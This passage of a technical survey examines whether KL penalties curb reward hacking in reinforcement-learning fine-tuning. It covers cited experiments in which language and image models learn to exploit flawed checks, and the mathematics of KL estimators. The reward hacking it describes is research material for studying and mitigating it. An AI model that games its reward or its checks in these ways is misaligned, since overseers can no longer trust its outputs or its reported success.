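A KL penalty cannot distinguish correct answers from hacks that earn the same reward, but training without one can shift the mixture much further toward hacks. Moya and colleagues showed this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits in a sequence. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers.

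After 20 rounds of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, the check accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. If the model had started with exactly the training mixture on every prompt, the optimum under any KL penalty would have kept correct answers and hacks equally common, so its accuracy could have approached 50 percent but not exceeded it. The correction described earlier, which uses audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct, reached 97.2 percent accuracy when it audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when it audited each one with probability 0.25.

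Preserving the reference's mixture can also do harm. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each exactly. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, the hack. At the start, about 13 percent of accepted answers were hacks.

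When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of hacks to 2.5 percent. Updates from the other problems, which all rejected that answer, made it less likely, and because the problems shared parameters, it also became less likely on the problem that accepted it. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, no problem's updates had this effect. The average share of hacks ended at 16 percent, with wide variation between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the share of hacks no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

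In the setting where training had suppressed the hacks, a KL penalty with weight 0.3 brought their share back to its starting level. Accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821, and the return of the hacks accounts for roughly 0.10 of that loss. The rest probably comes from answers that the check rejected on harder problems, which the penalty kept the model from learning. At this weight, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of acceptance by only exp(1/0.3) ≈ 28, which would raise the acceptance rate on a problem from 2 percent to 36 percent.

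Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the base model's mixture is better than the one training would reach. They used a tiny network and planted the wrong answers instead of letting the model discover them. Whether the effect is large in a full-size language model is an open question.

### Image generators

Training an image generator on a reward raises the same problem. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two proxy rewards. One measured how accurately the image showed requested text, and the other, GenEval, checked whether it contained the right objects in the right arrangement. Neither measured whether the image looked good, and without a penalty the model produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

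GARDO applies the KL penalty only where the proxy looks unreliable. In each batch, it compares the proxy's ranking of each image with the rankings from two other reward models, and penalizes roughly the tenth of the images that the proxy most overrates relative to those models. GARDO also resets the reference policy periodically and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

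The next table uses HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences that was not used in training, as a rough measure of quality. The first two GRPO runs omit the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation.

| Method | Text accuracy (proxy) | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
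| KL on every image, weight 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO, weight 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached the proxy scores of the unpenalized runs while losing much less quality. But the ordinary KL penalty gave the highest HPSv3 scores on both tasks, and GARDO's score after GenEval training was below the original model's. Without its diversity bonus, GARDO's HPSv3 scores fell to 9.22 and 8.61, so selective penalties and resets explain only part of the result. He and colleagues also report gains on other measures, but two of these, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are the models GARDO uses to choose which images to penalize.

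These scores compare runs after the same number of steps, so they show that the KL penalty slowed the damage, but not that it beat the best earlier point of an unpenalized run. The proxies also measure something people want, and in one task a stronger penalty mainly held back useful learning. He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. Accuracy was 9 percent with a KL weight of 0.04, 27 percent with 0.01, 28 percent with no penalty, and 38 percent with GARDO.

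Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, used no KL penalty. They trained an image generator that turns noise into a picture over a series of steps. Their method trains only a few of those steps at first and adds more over time. While generating images for training, it drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. The reward was CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. This score can be wrong, since a picture of cooked chicken beside a chessboard may score well for the prompt "chicken playing chess".

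On prompts about animals, iADD with a KL penalty had a CLIPScore of 0.380 and a success rate of 56 percent on rare prompts. In the main results, which did not use the penalty, these figures were 0.383 and 78 percent. Neupane and colleagues conclude that KL regularization reduced reward hacking but did not match iADD without it. The checkpoints were selected differently in the two cases, so the comparison does not give a precise estimate of the penalty's effect. Success on rare prompts is also defined by a high CLIPScore, so it measures the proxy. Human raters preferred iADD to two other trained models, but they did not compare it with the KL version.

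iADD also did not eliminate side effects. Neupane and colleagues trained a generator of room layouts to place a television stand facing a bed. After training with iADD, 59 percent of objects collided with others, up from 54 percent before training. With the two competing methods, 63 to 64 percent did.

### How training recipes use the penalty

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the KL term. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Those who drop it want the model to move further from its starting point, and the penalty slows training without reliably improving the result. The GSM8K comparison supports dropping the term when a rule checks the answer well, but not when another model acts as judge. The digit-replacement experiment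 shows that a rule can be exploited too.

A recipe that keeps the KL penalty must also set its weight. A fixed weight is simple, but its effect depends on the scale of the reward. GRPO usually divides each reward by s, the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same prompt. Dividing the reward but not the penalty has about the same effect as changing the weight from τ to τs. If s is 0.05, a weight of 0.04 acts like one of 0.002. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the scores are nearly equal and the differences may be mostly noise. He et al. found that removing this division reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

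The other option is to set a target for the KL divergence. The training program raises the weight when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The target does not depend on the reward's scale, but it controls only how far the policy moves. In the three-action example, a target of 0.39 nats gives τ = 1 and a true reward of 1.19. If the proxy assigned exploit its correct reward of −4, the same target would give τ ≈ 0.5 and a true reward of 1.83. The divergence is the same in both cases, so the controller cannot detect that one policy has moved toward an exploit.

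### Estimating the divergence

A language model has far too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it from samples. If the answers come from the current policy π, the average of log(π/π0) is the divergence. Single estimates can be negative and vary a lot. A common alternative is

π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π),

which is never negative and has the same average, provided that π can produce every answer the reference can. It usually varies less when the two policies are close.

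An estimator of the KL penalty can have the correct average and still give the wrong gradient. A change in the policy alters both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears. If the program subtracts log(π/π0) from the reward, the usual policy gradient accounts for both effects. Some implementations instead add the penalty to the loss as a separate term and differentiate only the estimate, which ignores the change in how often each answer appears. This could happen with GRPO, whose objective He and colleagues write with the KL term outside the reward.

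Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of ∇log π under π is zero. If the program differentiates only log(π/π0), the average gradient of the penalty is therefore zero, and the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to π0. The gradient of the alternative estimator is (1 − π0/π)∇log π. Its average under π is −Σ π0 ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the divergence with the two policies in the opposite order. Half the square of log(π/π0) has the correct average gradient, although its own average, unlike those of the other two estimators, is not the divergence.

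Reversing the order changes the optimal policy. Instead of an exponential tilt, the solution is

π(a) = τπ0(a)/(λ − r(a)),

where r is the reward and λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three-action example this gives:

| Penalty weight τ | π(exploit), intended KL | True reward, intended KL | π(exploit), reversed KL | True reward, reversed KL |
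|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003 | 1.44 | 0.127 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.47 | 0.561 | −1.60 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 1.19 | 0.780 | −2.80 |

The reversed divergence averages over the reference's answers, so it becomes large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference often gives, but it barely changes when the policy makes a rare answer common. At τ = 1, the policy in the last row has a reversed divergence of 1.5 nats and an ordinary divergence of 4.9. These values are for exact optima, and a run with few samples might not find the exploit action for a long time. Still, two programs with the same reward, reference and penalty weight can optimize different objectives, and the difference matters most for the rare, overrated answers that the penalty is supposed to control.
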